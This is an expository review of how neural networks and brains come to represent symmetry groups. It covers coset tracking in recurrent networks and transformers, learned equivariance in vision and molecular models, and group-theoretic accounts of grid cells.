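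The contrast with transformers was observed in particular training runs. None of 41 standard transformer checkpoints contained the cosets of a non-normal subgroup, but a transformer with added feedback between positions did contain them at one stage of training on S₄. This happened again when Zhang and Li repeated the run with the same random start, but not with two others. At a higher learning rate, the GRUs trained on A₅ ended at 3–4% accuracy and showed no recognisable coset stage.

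### Why the cosets form a dodecahedron

The three-element subgroup of A₅ leaves two objects in place and cycles the other three. Each of its 20 cosets therefore corresponds to one pair of locations for those two objects. For each coset, Zhang and Li averaged the network's hidden states when the running product was in that coset. In four of the six networks, the 20 averages differed mainly along three directions, and in the space of those directions they lay almost exactly at the vertices of a regular dodecahedron. Zhang and Li checked this by comparing the cosines between all pairs of points with those in a dodecahedron, which are √5/3, 1/3, −1/3, −√5/3 and −1.

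Representation theory derives the shape from two assumptions. The first is that every move acts on the averages by an orthogonal matrix, so that the point for coset qH is

$$v_{qH}=\rho(q)\,w,\qquad \rho(h)\,w=w\ \text{ for every }h\in H.$$

The second is that the points occupy as few dimensions as possible. The irreps of A₅ have dimensions 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the one-dimensional irrep is trivial, so three dimensions is the minimum. Both three-dimensional irreps consist of the rotations of a dodecahedron, with different labels for the rotations.

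The subgroup H determines the starting vector w up to scale. The number of independent directions that H leaves fixed is the average of the character over H. The character is 3 at the identity and 0 at the two turns by 120 degrees, so the average is (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1. Thus w must lie on a single axis, which runs through two opposite vertices of the dodecahedron. The stabilizer of w has order three, so the orbit of w has 60/3 = 20 points, which are the dodecahedron's vertices. With a stabilizer of order five, the same irrep would give the 12 vertices of an icosahedron.

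The same calculation shows that three dimensions are too few for tracking only one object. That task uses the cosets of A₄, and the three-dimensional character averages to zero over A₄, so A₄ fixes no nonzero vector in that irrep. It does fix one in the four-dimensional irrep, and the orbit of that vector consists of five equally spaced points. The other two networks, both LSTMs, combined the two irreps in seven dimensions. In the four-dimensional part, the averages grouped roughly by the location of one object. This grouping does not follow from the three-element subgroup alone, because that subgroup fixes a two-dimensional subspace there.

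A shape in the averages could still be a by-product that the network never uses. To test this, Zhang and Li paired sequences whose products lay in different cosets after 50 moves. They copied the three or seven components of the hidden state that carried the coset from one sequence (the donor) into the other (the recipient), and let the recipient continue with its own moves. Over the next 50 positions, 90.0–99.9% of predictions matched the coset reached by applying the recipient's moves to the donor's coset. When they copied everything except those components, 89.1–99.9% of predictions still matched the recipient's own coset. In the seven-dimensional networks, copying only one of the two irreps moved at most 21% of predictions to the donor's coset, while copying both moved over 99%.

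The moves also act on the averages as the theory requires. Fitted rotations predict where each move sends the 20 averages, with a relative squared error of at most 0.0023, compared with at least 0.65 for arbitrary permutations. Individual hidden states follow the rotations less closely, with errors of up to 0.085. Each step shrinks a state's deviation from its average to between 36% and 60% of its previous size, whereas a pure rotation would leave the size unchanged.

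The theory fails for some networks that track cosets. An LSTM trained on S₅ tracked 60 cosets in 59 dimensions, the most that 60 centred points can occupy. Swapping hidden states again transferred the coset, and linear maps with a constant term predicted the next state well. But composing the maps for two moves did not give the map for the product of those moves. Two further checkpoints failed the same test. These networks used the coset to make their predictions but did not update it by a linear representation of the group.

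The transformers' averages also formed the expected shapes, a triangle for A₄'s quotient C₃ and roughly an octagon for C₈. Replacing these components in the final layer changed the predicted coset at that position. But when Zhang and Li replaced the whole hidden vector at one position, just before the last layer, predictions at later positions almost always still followed the original running product. A state spread over several positions could produce this result. Recomputing the answer at each position would also be expected to produce it, and Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that attention makes such recomputation likely. A transformer can look up past inputs directly, so ordinary training does not push it to compress them into a running state.

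### Updates that cannot be undone

Every move so far has had an inverse, but many ordinary updates do not have one. Putting the ball in box 1, for example, gives the same result wherever the ball was before, so it cannot be undone. Such updates form a semigroup, in which composition is associative but moves need not be reversible.

Suppose there are two boxes, and let (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the ball's two locations. The two possible resets have the matrices

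$$R_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying a reset twice has the same effect as applying it once, so each matrix equals its own square and is therefore a projection. When one reset follows another, the result depends only on the last one, so R₁R₂ = R₁. Both matrices send the vector (1, −1) to zero, so they map the line it spans into itself.

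For a group, Maschke's theorem would guarantee a second line that both matrices preserve, but here there is none. R₁ sends every vector outside the first line to a nonzero multiple of (1, 0), and R₂ sends it to a nonzero multiple of (0, 1), so a second preserved line would have to contain both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is impossible. The representation therefore does not split into irreps, even though the semigroup has only two elements.

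A linear recurrent layer performs a reset by setting A to zero, which erases the old state, and adding B, which writes the new one. For a finite group, moving the origin to the average of an orbit removes B, because every group element leaves that point fixed. Two different resets share no fixed point, so no choice of origin removes B for both.

Grazzi and colleagues use this to cover every system with finitely many states. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that any such system can be broken into a cascade of simpler ones, where each update either permutes the states or sends them all to a single state. Each layer of the constructed network handles one stage of the cascade, using permutation matrices for the first kind of update and a zero matrix plus B for the second. In the worst case, the number of layers grows exponentially with the number of states. This construction shows that suitable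 weights exist, but not whether training finds them or what shapes the learned states would form.

Familiar shapes could survive even when some operations can't be reversed. For example, if a clock has a button that returns the hand to twelve, a network can still place the hours on a circle, rotate it for each turn, and use B to jump to twelve when someone presses the button. The hours remain an orbit of the clock group. But the button mixes frequencies, because it turns a uniform spread over the hours into a spike at twelve, which contains every frequency. It also makes twelve more common than the other hours, so statistics collected from such sequences need not have the clock's symmetry.

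## Do image networks learn symmetries that were not built in?

In the tasks so far, researchers chose a group and gave the network its elements as inputs. With photographs, the group acts on the pixels, and the network receives no information about it. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so shifting the image shifts its features, at least approximately. But most image networks have no built-in constraint that relates the features of a rotated or mirrored picture to those of the original. If a network is exactly equivariant to such a transformation, the theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues gives conditions under which the group also acts on its hidden layers. Real networks are at best approximately equivariant, so the question is how close they come and what form their features then take.

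### Fitted maps and families of neurons

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, tried to predict the features of a transformed image from those of the original. If φ(x) is the feature vector of image x and g is a transformation, they looked for a matrix A_g and a vector b_g such that

$$\phi(gx)\approx A_g\,\phi(x)+b_g\quad\text{for every image }x.$$

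The test is whether a single linear map takes the features φ(x) to φ(gx) for every image x. The test requires linearity because some map always exists when the features determine the image. One could reconstruct the image, transform it and compute the features again.

They began with hand-designed features that count the edge directions in each small cell of an image. Mirroring the image only permutes these counts, so A_g for mirroring is a permutation matrix. For rotations and changes of scale, they fitted A_g to 1,000 images. An unrestricted matrix had about a million entries and overfitted badly. Letting each output depend on only a few inputs worked much better.

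For convolutional networks, the fitted map was inserted as an extra layer and judged by how well the remaining layers still classified the images. In most layers, flips and rotations acted approximately as simple linear maps, and the features became more invariant with depth. If the fits were exact, the matrices would compose as the transformations do and form a representation on the space that the features span. With approximate fits, errors can accumulate when the matrices are multiplied, so composition has to be tested separately.

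In *Naturally occurring equivariance in neural networks* (2020), Olah and colleagues examined individual neurons in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found families of neurons that detect rotated, mirrored, rescaled or recoloured versions of the same pattern. In the circuits that build these neurons, the weights for one member of a family were transformed copies of the weights for another.

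Suppose a family has eight detectors, spaced 45 degrees apart. Turning the image by 45 degrees moves the activations one place around the family. These shifts form the regular representation of C₈, so each detector mixes all the frequencies, and separating them requires a Fourier transform across the eight activations.

### Measuring how fast a symmetry fails

Finding such families means inspecting neurons by hand. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) proposed an automatic measure in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. Let g_t be a rotation by a small angle t, and let ρ(g_t) describe how the output should change in response. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the actual output departs from the required one:

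$$\mathcal L f(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}\rho(g_t)^{-1}f(g_t x).$$

A classifier's output should stay the same when the image rotates, so ρ(g_t) is the identity and the Lie derivative is the rate at which the logits change as the image begins to turn. Averaging its squared length over many images and dividing by the number of outputs gives the local equivariance error. If the Lie derivative is zero for every image and every small rotation, the function is equivariant under all rotations. Small steps never lead to a reflection, so the measure cannot test mirror symmetry.

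The Lie derivative also obeys a chain rule. If a network first computes h and then f,

$$\mathcal L(f\circ h)(x)=(\mathcal L f)(h(x))+df\,(\mathcal L h)(x).$$

The first term is the error that f adds. The second is the error from h, which the derivative df of the later stage amplifies or dampens. Applying the rule repeatedly splits the total error among the layers. Changing the assumption about how the hidden features should transform changes the split but not the total.

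Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022) worked in the other direction in *LieGG*, recovering the symmetry from the trained network. A small linear transformation moves a point x in the direction Hx, where H is the transformation's generator. For rotations of the plane, H is a multiple of the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). If the output F does not change, then

$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,H_{ij}\,x_j=0$$

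at every data point. Each point gives one linear equation for the unknown entries of H, and a singular value decomposition finds the H that comes closest to satisfying all of them. The method therefore needs the network's gradients on data, and the weights alone are not enough. For images, Moskalev and colleagues considered only linear maps of the picture plane, which leaves four unknowns.

The method recovered a nearly pure rotation from a six-layer network trained to classify handwritten digits at all angles. It recovered a rotation mixed with scaling and shearing from a two-layer network trained on the same task with a quarter as many parameters. Neither network was fully invariant.

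### Hundreds of pretrained classifiers

Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance in 410 pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and mixers. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and process these much like words, while mixers also use patches but have no attention. Among models of equal accuracy, equivariance did not differ significantly between architectures. Many transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks, which one might expect to handle translation best. More accurate models had smaller equivariance errors for translation, rotation and shearing, although this correlation does not show that equivariance causes accuracy.

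The layer-by-layer analysis, on 100 ImageNet images, suggests why convolution gives so little advantage. In convolutional networks, much of the translation error came from nonlinearities and from layers that reduce the resolution. In transformers and mixers, cutting the image into patches contributed the most error, and the other nonlinear layers contributed the rest about equally.

Gruver and colleagues attribute most of this error to aliasing, which occurs when a pattern varies too quickly for the grid of pixels to capture. On a row of 16 pixels, a wave with ten cycles has the same values as a wave with six cycles, and when the first moves right, the second moves left. A nonlinearity such as ReLU creates high frequencies even when its input has none, so every architecture has the problem. The breakdown of the error by layer was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for translation,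 which supports this explanation.

Larger models, more data and better training methods often reduced the error more than a filter designed to prevent aliasing. One of these training methods relied on blending and splicing images, which has no obvious connection to symmetry. After further training on rotated digits, a pretrained transformer misclassified 1.14% of the test images, compared with 0.68% to 2.28% for six networks designed to handle rotation.

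The learned symmetry was weaker outside the training data. In both convolutional networks and transformers, errors were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images. These measurements also concern very small transformations, and a classifier can tolerate a one-degree turn but fail after a quarter turn.

### Large rotations in current vision models

DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer trained without labels, handles shifts much better than rotations. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports a test in which a simple classifier labels the parts of an image from DINOv2's features. The researchers transformed each image, computed its features, moved them back to their original positions and applied the classifier. The score, which measures overlap with the correct labels, was 0.762 for untransformed images and 0.760 after a shift that wrapped round the edges, but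 only 0.476 after a vertical flip and 0.456 after a quarter turn. A version without positional encoding fell just as far, to 0.436 after a quarter turn, so the information the model receives about each patch's position does not explain the drop.

This test assumes that a rotation moves features around the image without changing them. If a quarter turn also converted a feature for horizontal edges into one for vertical edges, the score would fall even though the features were equivariant. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) also leaves open whether the features are equivariant. It compared each image's features with those of rotated copies in CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL. Similarity fell as the angle grew in all four, most steeply in DINOv2. The features are therefore not invariant, but equivariant features would also change.

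Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid having to specify how features transform. They compute the inner products between the features of all pairs of images, once for the originals and once for the rotated copies. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between these two tables after centering. If the rotation acts on the features by an orthogonal matrix, the tables are identical and CKA is 1. The following table compares this measure with a relative version of the local equivariance error on sets of points in the plane. Lower values should mean more equivariance:

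| Model | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Ordinary network, rotated training data | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Ordinary network, unrotated training data | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Untrained network | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The exactly equivariant network ranks last on local error because the measure uses the wrong action on the features. The untrained network ranks first because its features hardly change with the input. The problem does not affect the overall errors of the 410 classifiers, because their final outputs should stay the same when the input is transformed.

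Schlesinger and colleagues then trained ordinary networks with and without data augmentation (adding transformed copies of the training examples). The tasks included image recognition, fluid flow and mechanical stress, with ten random starts for each model and dataset. Augmentation with rotations raised CKA in the last layer on most tasks, but not for colourising photographs, perhaps because that task depends more on texture than on position.

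### Unconstrained models of molecules

The laws that govern molecules have exact rotational symmetry, so a model's departure from it is unambiguously an error. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, studied PET, a transformer that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Nothing in PET enforces rotational symmetry, but its training data include random rotations. For an output that should transform by the irrep α, they define the equivariance error as

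$$A_\alpha(f,x)=\sqrt{\bigl\langle\lVert f(gx)\rVert^2\bigr\rangle_g-\bigl\lVert\bigl\langle\rho_\alpha(g)^{-1}f(gx)\bigr\rangle_g\bigr\rVert^2},$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over all rotations and reflections. This is the standard deviation of the predictions after rotating each one back to the original orientation. The median ratio of this error to the total prediction error was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. Most of PET's inaccuracy therefore has other causes.

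Models of this family do much worse on a stricter test. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, scored 64 pretrained models on how exactly their energies and forces respect rotational symmetry. Models with this symmetry built in scored above 0.98, while the PET, ORB and AllScAIP models, which have to learn it, scored close to zero. The score is exp(−d/λ), where d is the deviation and λ is 0.001, so a deviation of 0.01 gives a score of 0.00005. The two results are compatible, since a symmetry error can be small compared with a model's other errors and still be large enough to bring this score close to zero.

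Some models without built-in mirror symmetry learned it from data, and others did not. Hänseroth and Dreßler conclude that training set size alone does not predict which models learn it.

### Low error without separate irreps

A model can have a low equivariance error without learning anything about the symmetry. Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict a part of the electron density that transforms like spherical harmonics of degree 8. After 2,000 passes through the data, its prediction error had not improved, but its equivariance error had fallen because the model had learned to output zero, which is perfectly equivariant.

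To look inside the network, they split the features' average squared length into contributions from the different irreps:

$$\bigl\langle\lVert t(gx)\rVert^2\bigr\rangle_g=\sum_\alpha B_\alpha(t,x),$$

where t is any hidden feature vector. The irreps here correspond to the degrees of the spherical harmonics, with two versions of each that differ in how they behave under inversion. PET's hidden features were mostly of degree 0, with higher degrees mainly in the features for pairs of atoms. The decomposition explains the failure at degree 8, since the features contained almost nothing of that degree. Giving the network spherical harmonics up to degree 4 as inputs solved the problem, while stopping at degree 2 did not.

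When the target was a number that changes sign under reflection, PET made no progress for about 120 passes. Then components that change sign under reflection appeared in its hidden layers, and the error dropped sharply.

Every function on a compact group has such a decomposition, so the B values do not show that the irreps are separated within a network. In PET, the irreps remained mixed. The last hidden layer still contained a significant share of irreps not needed for the outputs, and the final linear layer filtered them out.

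Even a closed loop of features need not be the orbit of a representation. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four ReLU neurons that respond to an angle θ. Neuron i has activation ReLU(cos(θ − θ_i)), and the four preferred angles θ_i are 90 degrees apart. As θ goes round the circle, the activations trace a closed loop, from which a linear readout can recover the angle exactly. But the inner product between the activations for two angles 90 degrees apart varies between 0 and 0.5, depending on where the first angle lies relative to the preferred angles.

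A quarter turn permutes the four neurons, so the code carries a representation of C₄. But no linear map on the code reproduces the rotations between quarter turns. The curved response of a ReLU neuron contains frequency 2, which needs two dimensions to rotate continuously. The code's four dimensions hold a constant, two dimensions for frequency 1 and only one for frequency 2. The discrepancy shrinks quickly with more neurons of the same width. The cosine similarity varies by 0.50 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen.

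Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in three pretrained networks, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2-S. As they rotated an image, its features traced out a curve, but the similarity between two rotations depended on the starting angle as well as the angle between them. The derivation of circles from symmetry assumes that only the angle between them matters, an assumption that fails here. The researchers did not try to establish how common or how large such failures are.

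The evidence from colour is more favourable. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, varied the hue of rendered shapes and recorded the features of pretrained vision models. The first two frequencies accounted for 84–88% of the variation, and the corresponding planes of rotation were nearly the same for different shapes, with a cosine of at least 0.96. Operators built from this structure predicted the features of recoloured images with a relative error of 0.17–0.40%.

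Any smooth closed curve has most of its variation in low frequencies, so the shared planes are better evidence of a group action than the 84–88% figure. But this structure may not come from training. Under one protocol, an untrained network scored 0.976 and a trained one 0.868, and Sun concludes that much of the organisation comes from the input and the architecture.

### When a symmetry does not carry over

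A person who has seen many objects upside down can usually recognise a new one upside down. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) ask when deep networks can generalise in a similar way. Their theory concerns training sets that contain every rotation of some classes but only some rotations of others. It treats networks as kernel methods, which predict an image's label from its similarity to the training images. Very wide networks behave like this under some conditions.

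A small calculation shows how a symmetry can fail to carry over. Take two classes, each consisting of one object in N evenly spaced orientations, with labels 1 and −1. Let the similarity between two images be s(d), where d is the number of rotation steps between them, and multiply it by β if the images belong to different classes. Now remove one image of the first class from the training set. A kernel method that fits all the remaining labels exactly gives the missing image the value

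$$1-\frac{1+\beta}{\mu_0\,\overline{1/\mu}},\qquad \mu_k=\sum_{d=0}^{N-1}s(d)\cos\tfrac{2\pi kd}{N},$$

where the bar denotes an average over all N frequencies. The prediction is correct if this value is positive.

If different orientations of an object have no similarity, every μ_k is 1 and the value is −β. The method then assigns the missing image to the wrong class, because the only similar training image is the other object in the same orientation. With seven orientations, the similarities used earlier for the weekdays (1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1) and β = 0.6, the value is 0.64 and the prediction is correct. The value would be 0.78 if the two classes had nothing in common, so seeing every orientation of the second object made the prediction slightly worse. The method got the correct answer by interpolating between neighbouring views of the first object, without transferring any knowledge of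 rotation between the classes.

Augmenting every class avoids this problem, but for a single network it enforces the symmetry only on the training data. Averaging over many networks gives a stronger guarantee. If fully connected networks have initial weights drawn independently from the same distribution, and are trained by full-batch gradient descent on a set that contains all four quarter turns of every image, then their average output over all random starts is exactly invariant under quarter turns, even for images unlike any in the training set. This is because rotating a network's first-layer weights before training gives an equally likely starting point, and the resulting network responds to each image throughout training as the original responds to a rotated copy. A finite ensemble approximates this average. The individual networks can still violate the symmetry, so the average can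 be invariant even if no member's features form group orbits.

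## Does group theory explain grid cells?

Neuroscientists have applied representation theory to grid cells, neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex that help mammals keep track of where they are. A grid cell fires whenever the animal is near any point of a triangular lattice that spans its surroundings. Each point in the lattice has six equally distant neighbours, and researchers usually call the pattern hexagonal.

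Grid cells come in modules. The cells in one module have lattices that share the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*). A rodent has a handful of modules, each with a different lattice. Conjunctive cells also fire on a module's lattice, but only when the animal faces a particular direction. The system seems to serve path integration, which means updating an estimate of one's position from one's own movements. For example, mice got worse at path integration when removing a receptor disrupted their grid cells but left other spatial cells intact.

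### The torus in the recordings

The firing rates of a module's cells at any moment form a vector. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded hundreds of cells at once in rats and identified six modules. To find the shape that each module's vectors trace out, they placed a ball around every data point, grew the balls, and measured how long each hole in their union lasted. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed these four features while the rats explored an open arena, and each feature lasted longer than any feature in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

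In the open arena, the firing maps of single cells already imply that a module's activity forms a torus. If every cell's firing repeats on the same lattice, the vector of all their activities repeats on it too. Opposite edges of the lattice's repeating unit then correspond to the same activity, and gluing them together makes a torus.

Recordings from other conditions are more informative. On a wheel-shaped track, the lattices lost their strict regularity, but the torus remained and the cells kept their places on it. The torus also appeared in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, when the rats were not moving. This fits attractor models of grid cells, in which the connections between neurons confine the activity to a torus and the animal's velocity moves it along the surface. Timing may also matter. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal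 topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that neural oscillations play a key role in the appearance of the torus.

### Why commuting movements give plane waves

Let g(x) be the vector of firing rates at position x. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, require every movement Δ to have a matrix T(Δ) that updates this vector in the same way wherever the animal is:

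$$g(x+\Delta)=T(\Delta)\,g(x).$$

Two movements in a row amount to a single movement by their sum, so T(Δ₁ + Δ₂) = T(Δ₂)T(Δ₁). The matrices are therefore a representation of the group of movements in the plane. Four steps lead from here to waves:

1. Going east and then north leads to the same place as going north and then east, so the matrices commute.
2. Firing rates have an upper limit, so T(Δ) cannot stretch the vectors without limit as Δ grows. In a suitable basis, every T(Δ) is then orthogonal.
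3. The code therefore splits into complex irreps of dimension one, as for any abelian group. On each of them, T(Δ) acts as multiplication by a number χ(Δ) of length one, with χ(Δ₁ + Δ₂) = χ(Δ₁)χ(Δ₂).
4. The only continuous functions with this property are χ(Δ) = exp(ik·Δ). The wavevector k points in the direction in which the wave varies, and its length is 2π divided by the wavelength.

Each neuron's firing map is therefore a constant plus a sum of plane waves:

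$$g(x)=a_0+\sum_{d}\bigl[a_d\cos(k_d\cdot x)+b_d\sin(k_d\cdot x)\bigr].$$

These waves play the same role for the plane as frequencies do for the clock. Each wave takes up two dimensions and the constant takes up one, so a code with N neurons must contain fewer than N/2 waves.

The argument depends on the upper limit on firing rates. The code (x, y, 1) also has a matrix for every movement, but these matrices are shears, like those in the counterexample to Maschke's theorem, and x and y grow without limit. Dorrell and colleagues exclude such codes by treating the room as a small patch of a very large torus, whose group of movements is compact.

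### From waves to hexagons

Take three waves of equal wavelength whose wavevectors point 120 degrees apart, so that k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 0. Their crests run along lines at 60 degrees to one another. The sum

$$\cos(k_1\cdot x)+\cos(k_2\cdot x)+\cos(k_3\cdot x)$$

reaches its maximum of 3 wherever three crests meet. These points form a triangular lattice whose spacing is 2/√3, or about 1.15, times the wavelength. Shifting the origin gives the other cells of the module.

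But every other choice of wavevectors also meets the movement condition. A single wave gives stripes, two perpendicular waves give a square grid, and a random set gives an irregular pattern. The condition contains no length, so it cannot set the spacing. It also does not determine the maps of individual neurons, because mixing the neurons with any invertible matrix gives another code that meets the condition.

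Even the two-dimensional torus in the recordings follows from the group only if the cells of a module already share one lattice. *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) derives the torus from a theorem that every compact, connected, commutative group of continuous transformations is a torus. The paper infers compactness from the limit on firing rates, but a bounded code need not ever repeat. If three wavevectors have no whole-number relation to one another, their phases are independent, and as the animal moves over the plane they come arbitrarily close to every point of a three-dimensional torus. The hexagonal triple gives a two-dimensional torus because k₃ = −k₁ − k₂, so the first two phases determine the third. Two modules with unrelated lattices would together give a four-dimensional torus.

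*The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds a second argument for the torus. If the activity forms a closed surface that is flat everywhere, like the floor the animal walks on, and left and right stay distinct on it, then the surface must be a torus. This argument assumes from the start that the surface is closed.

### Codes that preserve distance

In *On Path Integration of Grid Cells*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2020) add a condition called isotropic scaling, under which a small step changes the activity vector by the same amount whatever the step's direction. They justify it on the grounds that random errors in the activity then cause errors in the estimated position that do not depend on direction.

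They prove that the hexagonal triple satisfies the condition. For a small step δ, the squared change in activity is proportional to

$$\sum_j (k_j\cdot\delta)^2=\tfrac32\,|k|^2|\delta|^2,$$

which does not depend on the direction of δ. However, two perpendicular waves give |k|²|δ|², which doesn't depend on direction either, so the condition allows square grids as well. The hexagonal code is better only for longer steps. For a step of 0.16 wavelengths, the change in activity varies with direction by 2.1% in the square code and by 0.02% in the hexagonal one. Gao and colleagues leave the proof that their condition leads to hexagons to future work, and Xu, Gao and colleagues say that they could not prove that hexagonal lattices are better than square ones.

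The evidence for hexagons in these models is therefore numerical. Gao and colleagues optimised a code of 192 model cells, with a matrix for every movement and a penalty for uneven scaling. A linear readout of the code also had to reproduce the activity of place cells, neurons that typically fire in only one or a few places. On a measure of hexagonal regularity, the model cells averaged 0.90, against 0.48 and 0.18 for two earlier network models. The spacings of their grids clustered around values with ratios of about 1.5, similar to those in rats. The hexagons disappeared when the researchers removed the scaling penalty.

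Gao and colleagues built the modules into the design, though, by dividing the cells into 16 blocks, each with its own matrices. Xu, Gao and colleagues also used blocks when they replaced the matrices with a recurrent network of ReLU neurons, which again learned hexagonal maps.

Xu, Song and colleagues tested whether a network will produce hexagonal maps if its activity lies on a torus and preserves short distances. They built the torus into the network, trained the network to preserve short distances, and varied the size of the torus in activity space. Hexagonal maps appeared only at intermediate sizes. Small tori gave diffuse maps and large ones gave nearly square grids.

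In *Hexagons all the way down*, Schøyen, Beshkov and colleagues (2025) assumed hexagonal maps and adjusted only the shifts between cells. Seven cells, with their shifts at the corners and centre of a hexagon, were enough to preserve distances almost perfectly. The shifts in one recorded module were arranged similarly. The study supports the idea that grid cells can measure distance, but it cannot explain why their maps are hexagonal, because that was assumed from the start.

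### Codes that are non-negative and well separated

Dorrell and colleagues combine the movement condition with three other requirements. Firing rates cannot be negative, each neuron has a fixed average squared firing rate, and the activity should differ clearly between positions. For the last requirement they minimise

$$\iint e^{-\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\,\chi(x,x')\,p(x)\,p(x')\,dx\,dx'.$$

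Here p(x) measures how often the animal visits x. The factor χ is near 0 when two positions are much less than some length l apart and near 1 when they are far apart. Once the activity vectors for two positions are several times σ apart, separating them further has almost no benefit.

Requiring firing rates to be non-negative favours lattices. Waves take negative values, so each neuron needs an added constant to keep its firing rate from going negative. The constant takes up part of the fixed budget without helping to distinguish positions. With equal waves, the share of the average squared firing rate left for the waves is 33% for a single wave, 20% for two perpendicular waves and 40% for the hexagonal triple. The triple's share is high because its sum never falls below −1.5. But adding a third wave with wavevector k₁ + k₂ to the perpendicular pair also raises the share to 40%, so this requirement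 does not favour hexagonal lattices over square ones.

The preference for hexagons arises because only a limited range of wavelengths is useful. Waves much longer than the area the animal visits hardly vary within it, and waves much shorter than l separate positions that don't need to be told apart. The useful wavevectors therefore lie in a ring, and a hexagonal lattice fits more of them into the ring than any other lattice. The three wavevectors in the hexagonal triple have equal length, whereas in the square example the added wave's wavevector is √2 times as long as the other two.

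Cells in a module share a lattice because the number of waves is limited. Shifted copies of one lattice all use the same waves, but every cell would need new waves if each cell's lattice had its own orientation. Because the lattice is shared, no cell in the module can distinguish positions one lattice step apart, but a second module with an unrelated spacing or orientation can. Parts of this argument are heuristic, but numerical optimisation produced three modules of roughly hexagonal cells without any built-in blocks.

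Dorrell and Whittington repeated such optimisations with and without the movement condition, and with two ways of rewarding separation. With few neurons, the best codes were:

| Reward for separating positions | Without the movement condition | With the movement condition |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing with separation | Place cells with one field | One grid module |
| Levels off once positions are distinct | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

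When there were more neurons than positions to encode, place cells were best in every case, so the movement condition matters only when neurons are scarce.

Hexagons can also appear without path integration. Dorrell and Whittington describe models that only preserve distances and still produce hexagonal cells, but the lattices fall into two groups oriented 30 degrees apart. Adding path integration aligns them. The group structure therefore mainly helps explain why cells within a module share an orientation. The hexagons, the spacing and the number of modules depend on the other assumptions.

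### The dispute over trained networks

The models described so far either impose the movement condition or assume the lattice. Sorscher and colleagues instead trained ordinary recurrent networks to path-integrate. They reported in 2019, and again in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), that these networks develop hexagonal grid cells if firing rates cannot be negative.

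Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), disputed that the path-integration task was responsible for grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, concentrating on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before. Most networks learned to path-integrate, but few developed grid cells, even though a network counted as having them if it had a single sufficiently grid-like unit.

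Whether the networks learned grid cells depended on how they had to represent position in their output. Networks that output coordinates did not learn grid cells, and neither did those that output the activity of place cells with plain Gaussian fields. Grid cells appeared when each model place cell's field had a positive centre and a negative surround, but only for particular versions of this shape. The networks almost always formed just one module, and its spacing grew with the field width the researchers chose.

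Fourier analysis explains why the surround matters. Long waves are the strongest component of a plain Gaussian, but a surround suppresses them and leaves a ring of preferred wavevectors. If the surround is a Gaussian twice as wide as the centre and their integrals cancel, the strongest wavelength is about 6.5 times the centre's standard deviation, and a hexagonal lattice of such waves has a spacing of about 7.5 standard deviations. But this analysis doesn't reliably predict what networks will learn. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for many centre-surround shapes that should have produced lattices, most networks scored no better than filtered noise.

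Sorscher and colleagues published a reply, and the critics responded with two more papers. In one, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), they argue that path-integrating networks almost never learn grid-like maps unless researchers introduce them by other means. Dorrell and Whittington do not think sensitivity to parameters is fatal, since the brain could use the parameters that work. They consider the surround a bigger problem, because plain Gaussians fit recorded place cells better.

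The trained networks may not use their grid cells for path integration. Dorrell and Whittington review studies in which networks relied on cells with striped maps and could path-integrate without the grid cells. A striped map is approximately a single plane wave, so these networks seem to use something close to the irreps of the group, while the hexagons come from the required output. Connections measured in the brain match a different mechanism, in which conjunctive cells pass activity from one grid cell to another whose lattice is shifted in the direction of travel. No trained network has reproduced this mechanism.

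Schaeffer and colleagues obtained several aligned modules from a trained network in *Self-supervised learning of representations for space generates multi-modular grid cells* (2023). As Dorrell and Whittington describe it, the network had non-negative activity and a learned weight matrix for each movement. Its training rewarded even scaling, limited activity, and the same kind of separation as in the work of Dorrell and colleagues. The result shows that these conditions are sufficient together, but not which of them are necessary, because the network combined almost all the earlier assumptions.

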